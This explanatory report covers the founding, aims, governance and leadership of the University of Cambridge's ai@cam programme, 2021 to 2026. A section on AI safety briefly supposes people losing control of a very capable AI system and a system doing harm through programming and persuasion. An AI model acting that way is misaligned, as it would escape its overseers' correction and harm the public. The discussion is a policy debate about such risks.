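# ai@cam: how the University of Cambridge founded its AI mission, and who leads it

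## How the University prepared and launched ai@cam, 2021 to 2023

ai@cam is the University of Cambridge's flagship mission on artificial intelligence: a small central programme that brings researchers from different departments together on public problems, without being a department itself. ai@cam's *Our vision* gives its purpose as AI innovation "that serves science, citizens, and society". It pays for research projects, puts academics in touch with government, and helps researchers and administrative staff learn to use AI. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, chairs it, and Jessica Montgomery directs it. The two led the review that set out the case for the mission, which the University announced on 2 May 2022. The earliest documents spell the name AI@Cam.

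### A university of independent parts

Cambridge groups its faculties and departments into six Schools: Technology, Physical Sciences, Clinical Medicine, Biological Sciences, Arts and Humanities, and Humanities and Social Sciences. Two central bodies sit above them. The Council handles overall strategy and finance, and the General Board oversees teaching and research. Many larger changes also need the consent of the Regent House, the voting body of academics and senior staff, which sometimes refuses. In 2023 it rejected the Council's proposals for emergency powers to protect students during a marking boycott, according to the *Annual Report of the Council for the academic year 2022–23* (2023) in the Cambridge University Reporter, the University's official gazette.

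Departments keep a good deal of independence, even in routine matters. Many ran their own computer networks, and in January 2022 the University's Audit Committee judged the resulting mix of networks a material risk. According to the Cambridge University Reporter (2022), the central IT service first worked with "willing departments" to build trust, and in June the Council approved a year-long pilot with a small number of institutions. If the University's central administration has to persuade departments to cooperate on networks, it is in no position to assign them research topics.

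Academic freedom gives individual scholars the right to choose what they study. Lawrence and Montgomery started from this principle in the mission's founding document, ai@cam's *Building Cambridge’s AI capabilities* (the 2022 review). They found AI work in all six Schools, from machine-learning theory to the curation of museum artefacts, and attributed both this variety and the difficulty of connecting it to academic freedom. A company that wanted help often had to go through a personal contact. Any joint effort on AI therefore had to rely on persuasion and eventually on money, which partly explains why the University began with a consultation.

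### Why the University acted when it did

The divisions between departments were old, but national policy changed in 2021 and early 2022, when the UK government published three papers that each left some work to universities. The 2022 review has a chapter on this policy.

The National AI Strategy (2021) set three aims: more discoveries made and commercialised in Britain, the largest possible economic gain from AI, and a trusted system of regulation. Universities could supply research and graduates, and advise on the rules. The review also included an international comparison, which placed Britain among the top five countries for AI research but found it weak at turning research into patents and businesses, and short of research infrastructure. The Innovation Strategy (2021) had similar aims for all technologies. Its four pillars were innovation in business, global talent, research institutions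 that serve local needs, and capability in key technologies.

The Levelling Up White Paper (2022) was more awkward for Cambridge. It aimed to narrow the gaps in living standards and health between British regions, partly by shifting research spending, and Cambridge is a rich institution in the region that already had the most research spending. Lawrence and Montgomery accepted this, and wrote that the University had to extend its "privilege" beyond the people in the Greater South East who already worked on AI. They proposed to do so through public services. Their example was Birmingham City Council, which in 2019 had promised net zero carbon emissions by 2030. To cut emissions from housing, its officials needed data on buildings, residents and local conditions. In many areas they had few reliable open sources, so they used reports prepared for other purposes. The review left open whether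 Cambridge had the contacts even to learn what such a council needed.

ai@cam itself drew up the chart in the review that matches national aims to Cambridge's possible roles, and none of this amounts to a government commission. But the timing makes sense, because the government had also promised to raise public spending on research and development to £20 billion a year by 2024–25, and a university was more likely to win a share with one joint response than with six separate ones.

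### The model of Cambridge Zero

The University had already launched one similar mission, Cambridge Zero, in 2019 to coordinate research, teaching and public engagement on climate change across departments. In partnerships listed in the 2022 review, astronomers worked on using thermal infrared telescopes to measure the energy that buildings give off, and conservation researchers worked on biodiversity and nature-based solutions. Cambridge Zero also took a prominent part in the academic side of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. According to the review, it produced research that informed government climate policy, including a report on public attitudes to net zero.

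This suggested to Lawrence and Montgomery that a flagship mission could give scattered researchers a focal point, and outsiders a single point of contact, while leaving every department in place. They concluded that Cambridge Zero had shown what the University could do by "marshalling resources behind a flagship initiative".

This is rather thin evidence. It is the University's own account of Cambridge Zero after about two and a half years, and it lists events, partnerships and a higher profile without estimating how much of the work would have happened anyway. The analogy also has a weakness. Climate change is one problem, with a target (net zero emissions) that people outside the University can check, whereas AI is a set of methods that a historian and an oncologist may use for unrelated ends. An AI mission therefore has to choose its problems first, and Cambridge Zero offered little guidance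 on how to do that.

### The consultation

Preparation started in late 2021 with a survey of Cambridge's research community. Workshops followed over the winter and into spring 2022. ai@cam's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) reports that more than 100 people were consulted.

According to the 2022 review, the survey led to three conclusions about what Cambridge should aspire to: to be a global leader in AI research, to lead in AI education, and to become a hub that links research with business, civil society and policy. People who work on AI would probably not object to any of these aims. The review gives no sample size, response rate or list of questions, and its acknowledgements describe the participants as a cross-section of the University's "AI community". A survey of that kind can reveal obstacles that an administrator would miss, such as a shortage of software engineers or a career system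 that penalises work between disciplines, and can identify people who will take part later. It can't show how far the rest of the University shared the enthusiasm, or whether researchers would have put AI ahead of other uses of the same money, unless someone asked them to choose.

Cambridge submitted 2,982 academic and research staff to the national research assessment of 2021. Even if everyone consulted came from that group, they would make up only three or four percent of it. That is a reasonable number of people to consult when designing a programme, though a small basis for claiming a mandate.

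The workshops probably won more goodwill than the survey did, since people who have helped to shape a scheme tend to defend it. The best sign of this is that the first call for projects later drew 73 proposals from 27 departments in all six Schools, but the call offered funding, so academics may have applied for the money rather than out of goodwill.

Three outside reviewers, Tabitha Goldstaub, Doug Gurr and Richard Jones, commented on earlier versions of the review. It acknowledges them but does not include their comments, so readers cannot tell what changed as a result.

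Anne Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist who was then Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research (the senior officer responsible for research across the University), wrote the foreword. She argued that it was time for Cambridge to act "in a joined up and collective way", and promised to build the initiative with its people as well as for them. Five other senior academics added statements of support. Three were the heads of the Schools of Clinical Medicine, Arts and Humanities, and Biological Sciences. The other two were a professor of engineering, from the School of Technology, and a research director at the Cavendish Laboratory, the physics department, from the School of Physical Sciences. Nobody represented Humanities and Social Sciences, which is a little odd for a document so concerned with AI's effects on society. The statements are warm but don't promise any funding or posts.

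### The announcement and the official record

The University made the mission public on 2 May 2022. The notice from ai@cam (2022) described the initiative as "currently in development" and invited readers to join a mailing list. Lawrence and Montgomery went further in a launch article on the University's main website, *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, writing that the review "signals the University's commitment" to a new wave of AI research.

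The review leaves unclear how firm that commitment was. It presents AI@Cam as the University's strategic approach to AI, but it doesn't say who commissioned or approved the work, and it contains no budget. Ferguson-Smith is the nearest thing to a sponsor, through the foreword. All three of ai@cam's annual reports also list the Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research as a member of the Steering Group, the panel of senior academics that guides the mission. In practice, ai@cam seems to report to the University's leadership through that office.

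The Cambridge University Reporter, the University's official publication, contains little about the preparation and launch of ai@cam. In December 2022 it published the annual reports of the Council and the General Board for the year of the launch. Their sections on research cover the national research assessment, reviews of individual departments and funders' terms at length, but do not mention ai@cam. In April 2022, the month before the launch, members of the two bodies discussed a new research strategy under the headings of people, ideas and themes, and funding, but the account of that discussion does not mention AI. A year later, the Council and its colleagues spent their strategy meeting on finances, staff and the climate, and agreed that Cambridge needed a unified academic vision informed by those of the Schools. The Council again named several strategic priorities for 2023–24, including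 staff, student workload, climate, finance and buildings, but not AI.

No formal decision to found ai@cam, and no initial budget for it, has been found in the public record. The University does publish such details for some programmes. The same December 2022 issue of the Cambridge University Reporter gives the cost of a student mental health programme, about £4.7 million over three years, and names the committee that provisionally approved it. The most likely explanation is that ai@cam, though described as a "flagship", began too small to need a decision at that level, perhaps within the budget of the Pro-Vice-Chancellor's office, but no document confirms this. In July 2026, ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) still gave no sum, referring to "a modest central investment".

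### 2022 or 2023?

ai@cam's own documents disagree about its age. The 2022 review "marks the initiation of AI@Cam". Yet ai@cam's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) states that the University established it in 2023. Montgomery and Lawrence (2024), in *ai@cam Annual Report 2023-24*, called the period they covered the "first year of operations", and the report of July 2026 calls 2025–26 the third.

The University founded ai@cam on 2 May 2022, when it publicly announced the mission's name, purpose and two leaders. Regular operations began in 2023. The annual reports count from that year, although the first report's list of highlights goes back to December 2022. 2023 is therefore the right year from which to count ai@cam's results.

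### From announcement to first call

In May 2022 Lawrence and Montgomery promised a strategy and a roadmap "in the coming months", after further consultation, but the next steps took longer. ai@cam held a workshop on AI teaching in spring 2023. By June it had formed a Steering Group, which prompted it to bring administrative staff together that month to discuss how the University could build up its expertise. That summer it opened its first funding call, for a scheme named AI-deas. Applicants met at a workshop in November 2023 to merge their proposals into larger ones, and the five winning projects started in spring 2024.

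Almost two years passed between the announcement and the first funded research. Selection took well under half of that time, and most of the delay came before the call opened. ai@cam has not explained the delay. An Acting Vice-Chancellor ran the University from October 2022 until the end of June 2023, strikes disrupted the year, and the Council expected a material deficit in the core academic budget for both 2022–23 and 2023–24. Any of these could have delayed a new programme with no recorded budget of its own, though nobody has made that connection in print.

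The delay mattered more than it would have in most fields. The review's main example of what AI could do for science was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the Cambridge survey. By the time the first call opened, language models had changed what researchers in every department could attempt, and the priorities gathered in the survey were nearly two years old. ai@cam acknowledged the change of pace in 2025, when it moved from two-year research programmes to six-month projects for its next round.

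The delay had some benefit, since grants awarded in the summer of 2022 would have gone to projects designed before ChatGPT, and some of them would have dated quickly. It more clearly hurt staffing. In the annual report of March 2024, Lawrence and Montgomery were still looking forward to the arrival of a core team. Until then, they relied on other parts of the University and tested some ideas from the 2023 teaching workshop through the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, a separately funded training scheme they had been running since before the mission existed.

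## Choosing the aims and the form of the mission

In their 2022 review, Lawrence and Montgomery argued that Cambridge had enough AI research but was bad at putting it to use. They described nine tensions between what the University wanted to do with AI and what it could do, grouped under collaborations, culture and context. The aims and form of ai@cam are both based on that list.

### Nine tensions

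Three of the tensions concern collaborations. Practical problems need several kinds of expertise, but academics mostly pursue questions that arise within their own field. Small, flexible teams are good at inventing things, whereas getting an invention into daily use takes larger teams, more engineers and stricter procedures. Users also expect more of AI than it can deliver.

The cultural problems Lawrence and Montgomery list are the slow pace of research compared with decisions in government and business, a career system that gives academics little reason to cooperate, and University procedures that delay new projects. The problems they list under context are the gap between Cambridge's local strength and its national ambitions, the shortage of AI experts, and the risk that the current excitement will not last.

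Hype appears in two of the groups. Lawrence and Montgomery conceded that many of these problems are not unique to AI. Hype, careers, administration and the shortage of experts shaped the mission most.

Researchers who work across fields find it harder to advance their careers. Within a single field, people broadly agree on what good work looks like, and work that meets that standard leads to publications, grants and promotion. A project that crosses fields has to satisfy several audiences, and no ready group of peers can judge the whole of it. Useful AI work also often consists of applying a known method to a new problem, which may be very useful to a hospital but will not seem new to a machine-learning journal's reviewers. Short research contracts make the problem worse, because people leave at about the time the team has learned to understand each other.

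The review is vaguer about administration. Lawrence and Montgomery wrote that many University processes do not naturally allow for flexibility and speed, but gave no figures, such as the time it takes to sign a contract with an outside partner.

AI experts are in short supply. According to one analysis, job advertisements for data scientists rose nearly 13-fold between 2013 and 2018. Industry also hires away the research engineers who turn prototypes into working software. If every department at Cambridge took its AI questions to the same few machine-learning specialists, those specialists would have no time left for research. Because companies compete for the same people, the University couldn't fix this by hiring alone and had to teach researchers in other fields to do more of the work themselves.

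### The evidence on hype

Lawrence and Montgomery took their examples of AI hype from medicine. They cited a review that examined hundreds of AI tools for detecting Covid-19 in chest images and predicting how patients would fare, and found none fit for clinical use. They also reported that 94% of AI systems for breast cancer screening were less accurate than two or more radiologists together.

They took the second figure from an annual survey of the AI industry, and it is slightly wrong, as the original finding was worse for AI. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* that 34 of 36 systems (94%) were less accurate than a single radiologist, and that all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists in agreement. Those results came from three studies of past mammograms from 79,910 women.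 Five smaller laboratory studies had found AI better than a single radiologist, but the larger studies did not confirm this, and nobody had yet measured accuracy in live screening.

This evidence dates from 2021 and is now an outdated guide to what AI can do in screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this method detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial established that the AI-supported method was no worse on this measure, not that it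 was better. Its results don't contradict the 94% figure, which concerns AI working alone, because MASAI tested AI working with radiologists.

Cambridge researchers are now testing the same idea in England. In November 2026, they and colleagues at the University of Warwick, where Freeman's team worked, launched a trial called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report, says that at least one radiologist will still read every image and that the National Health Service will change its procedures only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice. The review's general advice to test AI where people will use it before promising anything has proved more reliable than its numbers.

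### Three ambitions and five functions

The review adopted the consultation's three ambitions, for research, education and an innovation hub, without numerical targets or deadlines. Each is partly about serving the public. Research leadership includes matching AI development to citizens' priorities, education includes making AI accessible outside the University, and the hub is meant to help charities and government as well as business.

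To pursue them, Lawrence and Montgomery gave ai@cam five functions. They did not pair the functions with the nine tensions, but most of the pairs are easy to work out.

| Function | What ai@cam would do | Tensions it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary research | Help departments design joint projects around scientific and public problems | Practical problems against academic specialisms; career incentives, in part |
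| Partnerships | Give companies, public bodies, charities and affected communities a say in research design | Inflated expectations; excitement that may not last |
| Space for new projects | Let teams set up and test projects quickly, with less paperwork | Invention against wide deployment; slow administration |
| Teaching | Train students, researchers and professionals to use AI in their own fields | Demand for experts beyond supply |
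| Links to national priorities | Connect researchers with policymakers and with organisations across the UK | Slow research against quick decisions; local strength against a national role |

Teaching is the best match because each biologist who learns to train a model slightly reduces the demand on the computer scientists, and the benefit lasts after the course ends.

ai@cam is least able to help with careers. It can fund a joint project, which makes up for some of what a researcher loses by taking part, but other people decide on promotions. Its control over administration is also limited, because a small programme can simplify its own grants but not the University's contracts. In both areas, ai@cam can do little more than ask others to make changes. Lawrence and Montgomery evidently saw this, because they added that ai@cam would work with the University's leadership to remove institutional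 barriers.

### What "science, citizens, and society" means

The phrase covers three kinds of beneficiary. For science, ai@cam wants researchers in fields such as genomics or climate science to have AI tools they can use. For citizens, it wants the people whom a system affects to help shape it. The review's model for this was a group of ovarian cancer patients at the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Centre, who help frame research questions and tell those running trials what it is like to take part. Society is the most loosely defined of the three, and mostly means public services, and regions and organisations that have so far gained little from AI. More recently, the University of Cambridge's *Shaping AI for everyone* describes the aim as putting AI tools "directly into the hands of those closest to the challenges we face".

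Unequal access is central to Lawrence and Montgomery's argument. They reasoned that AI first benefits organisations that already have well-kept data and skilled staff. Those organisations become more productive and pull further ahead, while many smaller firms and poorer places gain little. The people who build the systems are also an unrepresentative group. Boys outnumbered girls six to one in computer science classes, according to a report that Lawrence and Montgomery cited. Because the market does not spread the benefits evenly on its own, a publicly minded university has a reason to do more than good research, and one as well endowed as Cambridge has a particular duty to.

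In the launch article on the University of Cambridge's website, Lawrence and Montgomery wrote that people treat AI like Panacea, the Greek goddess of the universal remedy. They said ai@cam would be closer to her sister Hygeia and would look after the health of the whole research system.

Part of the argument is now out of date. In early 2022, using AI usually meant building a system from one's own data, which small organisations could rarely do. A small charity can now use a general-purpose language model without any data scientists. The gap has narrowed for writing and routine analysis, but it remains for work that depends on good local data, the kind of work the review mostly discussed.

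### Connecting existing work

Lawrence and Montgomery wrote that people across the University already carried out the five functions in various ways, and that the approach was "not to centralise these functions". ai@cam would build on what worked, fill gaps and introduce people to one another.

They hoped the effect would last. They wrote that academic fields which "fire together, wire together", a phrase borrowed from neuroscience, where cells that are active together strengthen their connections. A historian and an engineer who have worked together once will find it easier the second time, and cooperation between departments will eventually become routine. If that happened across the university, Cambridge would no longer need much of ai@cam.

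This form is cheap and quick to start. Researchers stay in their own departments, where they keep up with their subject, and the University can end the programme without closing anything. But the form is also weak, because nobody has to cooperate and the programme depends heavily on the energy of a few people. If the grants end, little may remain except events and a mailing list. The review contains studies of two heavier alternatives.

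Cyber Valley is a research consortium in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region of Germany. The state of Baden-Württemberg founded it in 2016 with two universities, the Max Planck Society and seven companies, including Amazon, BMW and Bosch. By the time of the review, its backers had invested over 180 million euros in research groups, academic posts, graduate training and buildings. Lawrence and Montgomery concluded that such a coalition could greatly increase AI funding if it connected local industry with local research.

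The state's commitments had since grown to about 433 million euros by the end of 2024, according to the science ministry's reply to a member of the state parliament, printed in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025). About 300 million euros of this was for buildings. One of them, Cyber Valley 1, cost the state about 77.2 million euros and opened in November 2025, as Cyber Valley (2025) announced, five years after state funding for it began.

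A large public commitment can draw in other money. The Hector Foundation II gave 100 million euros to a new AI institute in Tübingen, according to idw (2024), a German science news service. Six of the founding companies contributed far less, creating a research fund of five million euros in total, according to Cyber Valley (2025). That is little more than one percent of what the state committed.

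Cyber Valley's size also brought opposition, and in November 2018 students occupied a lecture hall at the University of Tübingen. *BM75* (2018), a statement of support from the European Students' Union, lists their grievances as underfunding and prestige projects and singles out Cyber Valley's ties to Amazon and to firms that develop military technology. According to *2018*, Cyber Valley's page on its own history, the protest surprised many in the consortium, which concluded that the public had to have a part in decisions. The protest bears directly on ai@cam's promise to involve affected communities, but the review does not mention it.

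Cyber Valley's results were also hard to measure, despite its funding. The ministry called the balance of costs and benefits positive throughout, but it is the funder and does not count the professorships involved. It regards any researcher at the partner institutions who works on AI or robotics as part of Cyber Valley. In that respect Cyber Valley is also a network, though it has far more money and some very good buildings.

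The model at the University of California, Berkeley, was a new academic unit, the Division of Computing, Data Science and Society. Launched in 2019, it linked computing and statistics with the natural and social sciences and the humanities. Lawrence and Montgomery were interested in its teaching, which included summer schools for school pupils, foundation courses for undergraduates from any background, open course materials, and ethics modules that some degrees require. A unit with its own staff and courses can offer this teaching to thousands of students, whereas ai@cam has to persuade each department to change its syllabus.

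In 2023 the university's governing board approved turning the division into a full college, Berkeley's first new one in more than 50 years. EdScoop's *UC Berkeley to open college of computing, data science* reports plans for a new building and 14 faculty posts. The University of California's *Consolidated Capital Report* (2025) still listed the building among projects in progress. Commitments like these are hard to reverse, which is a problem when money is tight, and a recent University of California budget plan describes growing financial pressure on its campuses. A separate college can also lead other departments to see AI as the college's responsibility and stop developing their own expertise.

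Cambridge was right to start by connecting people, though it may not have had much choice, since there is no recorded budget for ai@cam, let alone one on the scale of Baden-Württemberg's. A smaller project in the review, Data Science of the Natural Environment, was a closer precedent. Lancaster University and the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology chose its three problems (melting ice sheets, air quality and land use) together with the people who would use the results. The project needed no new institution, but it relied on researchers giving their time, for which academics get little career credit.

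### What Birmingham would need

Readers can use the review's example of Birmingham City Council, which wants to cut carbon emissions from housing, to check whether the five functions are useful together. The council can use its legal powers over planning and land, pay to improve the social housing it owns, or try to influence others.

If it wants to decide which of its own homes to insulate first, somebody has to find out who holds the necessary data and combine it in a usable form. Somebody then has to show officials the options before they set the budget.

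ai@cam's links to national priorities would give the council a way in, so that an official with no friends in Cambridge could find the right researchers. Through partnerships, officials and tenants would help set the question, which might turn out to be about cold homes as much as carbon. The research function would supply a team, perhaps an engineer, a social scientist and a machine-learning specialist. A space for new projects would let them start within weeks, and teaching would leave council staff able to run and check the system once the researchers had gone.

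In principle, then, every function has a role. But none of them supplies the data, and Lawrence and Montgomery acknowledged that such projects fail without access to data and computing power. The council already had help from a government-funded unit on heat networks and from the University of Birmingham, so Cambridge would need to offer something that a nearer university could not. By then, the council's main difficulty was moving from pilot projects to wide use. Researchers are good at pilots, but expanding them takes suppliers, trained installers and capital, which a university is much less able to provide.

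### How far ai@cam is an AI safety programme

In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, even when it becomes more capable than they are. Lawrence and Montgomery used the word to mean matching AI development to the priorities of citizens and society, which is mainly a question of who chooses the projects and who gains from them. By safety they mostly meant that a system in use should work reliably, with someone overseeing it. Their chart of AI research at Cambridge lists "safety, security and control" as one of more than two dozen themes, alongside transport, quantum computing and financial services. ai@cam is therefore a programme for useful and fair AI that includes safety research but doesn't prioritise it.

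Others at Cambridge had long argued for more attention to the worst outcomes. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, including advanced AI. Price argued at the time that uncertainty about the danger's size and timing was a poor reason to dismiss it. David Krueger, then in Cambridge's engineering department, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

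The main argument for this view is that some mistakes with AI may be impossible to correct. A council can replace a poor housing model the following year, but if people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get a second chance. Companies also have commercial reasons to develop AI for hospitals and factories, but weaker ones to study dangers that would fall mostly on others. A small programme might achieve more by working on one neglected problem than by spreading its money over many.

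One reason for a broad mission is that AI systems have already caused harm, for example by failing the people they are supposed to serve. Working on these harms gives researchers practice in testing and monitoring, which they would also need for more dangerous systems. Another reason is that a mission devoted to severe risks would have offered little to most of the six Schools, and Cambridge already had a centre for that subject.

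Breadth was the sensible choice for a programme that had to win over the whole University. But asking communities what worries them brings up harms they have met or can easily picture, and is likely to miss one without precedent. ai@cam could have made severe risk one of its chosen problems, alongside health and climate, with the existential risk centre as an obvious partner. The review doesn't mention the centre or explain why not, and the omission looks more serious now than in 2022 because AI systems have become much more capable.

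## Who leads ai@cam and how it is governed

ai@cam's preference for everyday uses of AI over severe risks fits the career and stated views of its chair, Neil Lawrence. He had worked on machine learning for about 20 years, in universities and at Amazon, before he and Jessica Montgomery led the 2022 review. Montgomery, the director, came to AI from Parliament and science policy.

### Lawrence's path to the mission

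Lawrence completed his PhD in Cambridge's computer science department in 2000. He then worked at Microsoft Research and at the universities of Manchester and Sheffield, mostly on probabilistic models, which attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. At Sheffield he was a professor in both neuroscience and computer science, according to *Professor Neil Lawrence*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

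He then spent three years as Amazon's director of machine learning in Cambridge. *Neil Lawrence*, a biography from the Portuguese foundation FFMS, lists the Alexa voice assistant, Prime Air delivery drones and the company's supply chain among his projects. In such projects, a model is of little use until engineers have built it into a much larger system.

Lawrence drew a similar lesson from Data Science Africa, an organisation that connects machine-learning researchers in Africa to solve local problems. In the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, he said that people in Britain or Europe rarely ask a researcher to look at a problem "from end to end", meaning from gathering data to using the result. He could work that way in Africa and wanted to do the same at Cambridge. This is probably one source of ai@cam's practice of starting with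 a practical problem and building a team around it.

He has also advised the government for years. He worked with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and with the AI Council, which ML@CL's *AI policy and data governance* describes as an independent committee that advised the government from 2018 to 2023. He spoke to a House of Lords committee in September 2023, during its inquiry into large language models. More recently, ai@cam reports, he has given evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee and chaired a working group on healthcare AI for the medicines regulator, the MHRA.

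### His views on AI and who should steer it

In *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence (2024) asks what AI means for people's sense of who they are. The title refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who held that matter cannot be divided forever. Lawrence argues that machines can similarly take over one part of human intelligence after another, but an indivisible core will remain.

His argument starts from the speed of communication. In a talk in July 2026, Lawrence (2026) said that humans communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute and machines at 600 billion, which is 300 million times faster. A person's brain computes far more than the person can express. People make up for this by guessing what others think and relying on trust and a shared culture. In Lawrence's view, human intelligence developed around this limit. A machine without the limit has a different kind of intelligence, so it makes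 little sense to place the two on a single scale.

This is why he rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. According to the headline of New Scientist's *Neil Lawrence interview*, he calls it "nonsense". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Atomic Human*, from the University of Texas, nevertheless describes him as an optimist about AI who does not expect machines to take over soon.

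Lawrence is more worried about the people who own the machines. In *Preserving the Human in the Age of AI*, a talk at an education festival, Lawrence (2025) quoted the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that "we must break with the habit of deference to great men". His list of writings includes a Sunday Times article headlined with the complaint that Big Tech "just sees dollar signs". ai@cam summed up his advice on regulation in the headline "Do not stop listening to the people".

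Since before language models became common, Lawrence has opposed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence, an intelligence that outperforms people at everything. He has three main objections. Abilities may trade off against each other, so that a machine cannot surpass people in all of them at once. Uncertainty grows so quickly with time that extra computing power soon stops improving a forecast, which limits how far ahead any intelligence can plan. And a system that pursued one crude goal at any cost would be too stupid to count as superintelligent. He concluded that talk of Armageddon could distract people from existing problems, above all the power that companies gain by collecting personal data.

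David Krueger, the former Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2024 call for more safety spending, has given the best reply to the last point. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity* (2023), he granted that extinction risk is more speculative than problems such as bias, but argued that both have the same basic solution and that a serious public discussion is overdue. If he is right, ai@cam, which already brings the public into decisions about AI, could take up severe risks with little extra effort. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the blunter reply that by this logic "everything distracts from everything". One participant objected that people do have to set priorities, which is certainly true of a programme as small as ai@cam.

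Lawrence's other objections are good arguments against an all-powerful machine, but they don't show that advanced AI is safe. A system can do great damage if it is good enough at a few things, such as programming and persuasion, and controls something important. It doesn't need human empathy or a 30-year plan, and it doesn't have to qualify as a "superintelligence".

Norman Lewis criticised the book from the opposite side. In *Will AI redefine what it means to be human* (2024), he saw the fear of AI as a sign of a misanthropic age and complained that Lawrence forgets that people drive their own history.

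### Montgomery's path to the mission

Montgomery began her career in Parliament, where as a senior clerk in the House of Commons she managed inquiries for several select committees, including those on transport and on science and technology. These committees are groups of MPs that examine government policy. She then moved to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to ai@cam's page *Jess Montgomery*, she established and led the Society's programme on AI, which combined policy work, public dialogue and international cooperation.

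At Cambridge she became director of the Data Trusts Initiative. A data trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes, so that a patient or customer does not have to negotiate alone with a large organisation. The initiative supported pilot projects to test whether such trusts work in practice. Lawrence shared this interest and co-led the work on data trusts at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. His profile on an OECD website, *Neil Lawrence*, lists two articles on data that he and Montgomery wrote with Seongtak Oh in 2021 and early 2022. Data trusts would also address his complaint about personal data, because they would move some control from companies to the public.

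Several parts of ai@cam resemble Montgomery's earlier jobs. The Policy Lab puts researchers in front of officials, much as a select committee clerk finds witnesses and turns their evidence into something politicians can use. ai@cam's public dialogues continue her work at the Royal Society. In 2025–26 their findings helped set the criteria for choosing local government projects, which gave residents some influence before the money was spent. The grant scheme, AI-deas, is described as an incubator, as the Data Trusts Initiative was. These similarities don't prove that Montgomery designed these parts alone, and the consultation may have supported the same choices. But a mission led by two machine-learning professors would probably have given less attention to the public.

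### The Accelerate Programme

The pair already ran one programme across departments, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. It helps researchers in other sciences use AI in their own work through courses, engineering support and joint projects. The courses now range from basic Python programming to language models.

Accelerate gave Lawrence and Montgomery a working example of what they later proposed for the whole University. Its small team served many fields, and researchers learned new methods without leaving their departments. But Accelerate had its own funding and one main function, whereas ai@cam started with five functions and no recorded budget.

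ai@cam still depends on Accelerate for much of its AI training for researchers. In July 2026, it expected Accelerate's courses to continue for the rest of the year and gave no later date. If the programme ended without a replacement, ai@cam would lose much of its teaching.

There is some confusion about Montgomery's title because she has two roles. She is Executive Director of the Accelerate Programme, according to Accelerate Science's *Jessica Montgomery*, and Director of ai@cam, according to ai@cam's July 2026 annual report and a profile on the website of the University's Bennett School of Public Policy.

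### Who does what

ai@cam has not published a formal division of duties between its chair and director, but the record suggests one. Lawrence is the mission's public voice and its link to ministers, Parliament and the AI research community. Montgomery runs the programme. They share the strategy, and both signed the "introduction from the chair" in the first annual report.

In June 2026, ai@cam's *Professional Services* listed only two people: Annabelle Scott, the programme manager, and Elinor Pegler, the communications manager. No later change in any of the four posts is on record. The programme manager has a lot of work. When the University of Cambridge advertised the job in September 2025, on a six-month contract, the successful applicant was to help deliver AI-deas, including its new six-month projects, launch an "AI Observatory" for cooperation with industry, and support policy work,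 including a scheme for AI in public services. The 2022 review had blamed short research contracts for breaking up teams just as they began to work well, and the same could easily happen in ai@cam's office.

At its first meeting, the Steering Group considered which large initiatives ai@cam should launch, and ai@cam then launched AI-deas. Lawrence and Montgomery sit on the group with nine other academics. The table compares those nine across the 2024 and 2026 annual reports.

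| Field | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, statistics and astronomy | John Aston, Colm-cille Caulfield, Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb | John Aston, Colm-cille Caulfield, Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb, Richard McMahon |
| Engineering and manufacturing | Simon Godsill, Tim Minshall | Simon Godsill, Tim Minshall, Richard Turner |
| Medicine and biology | Mireia Crispin, Anne Ferguson-Smith | Mireia Crispin |
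| Social science | Diane Coyle, Gina Neff | Diane Coyle |

Ferguson-Smith, who wrote the foreword to the review, was Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research in 2024. Aston held the office by 2026. The handover was easier because Aston, a statistician, already belonged to the group and knew the mission.

Neff, who directs Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, stepped back in autumn 2025. ai@cam gave no reason, but she may have had too much to do. She is also deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme that lists her as a professor at Queen Mary University of London.

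Seven of the nine members stayed on, but the group's range of disciplines narrowed. Five members came from mathematics, the physical sciences or engineering in 2024, and seven did in 2026. Over the same period, ai@cam did more work with councils and began a project on cultural heritage, yet the group has only one social scientist and nobody from the humanities. It also has no members from outside the University, so residents can influence particular projects through the public dialogues but have no seat on the group that guides the whole mission. It is unclear from the membership lists whether the group can overrule the chair and director, who are both members.

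### Leaders who wrote the plan

Lawrence and Montgomery made the case for the mission and then took charge of it, so they already knew why the plan included each function and had met many of the people whose help they needed. A new leader would have spent months learning the plan and might have wanted a different one.

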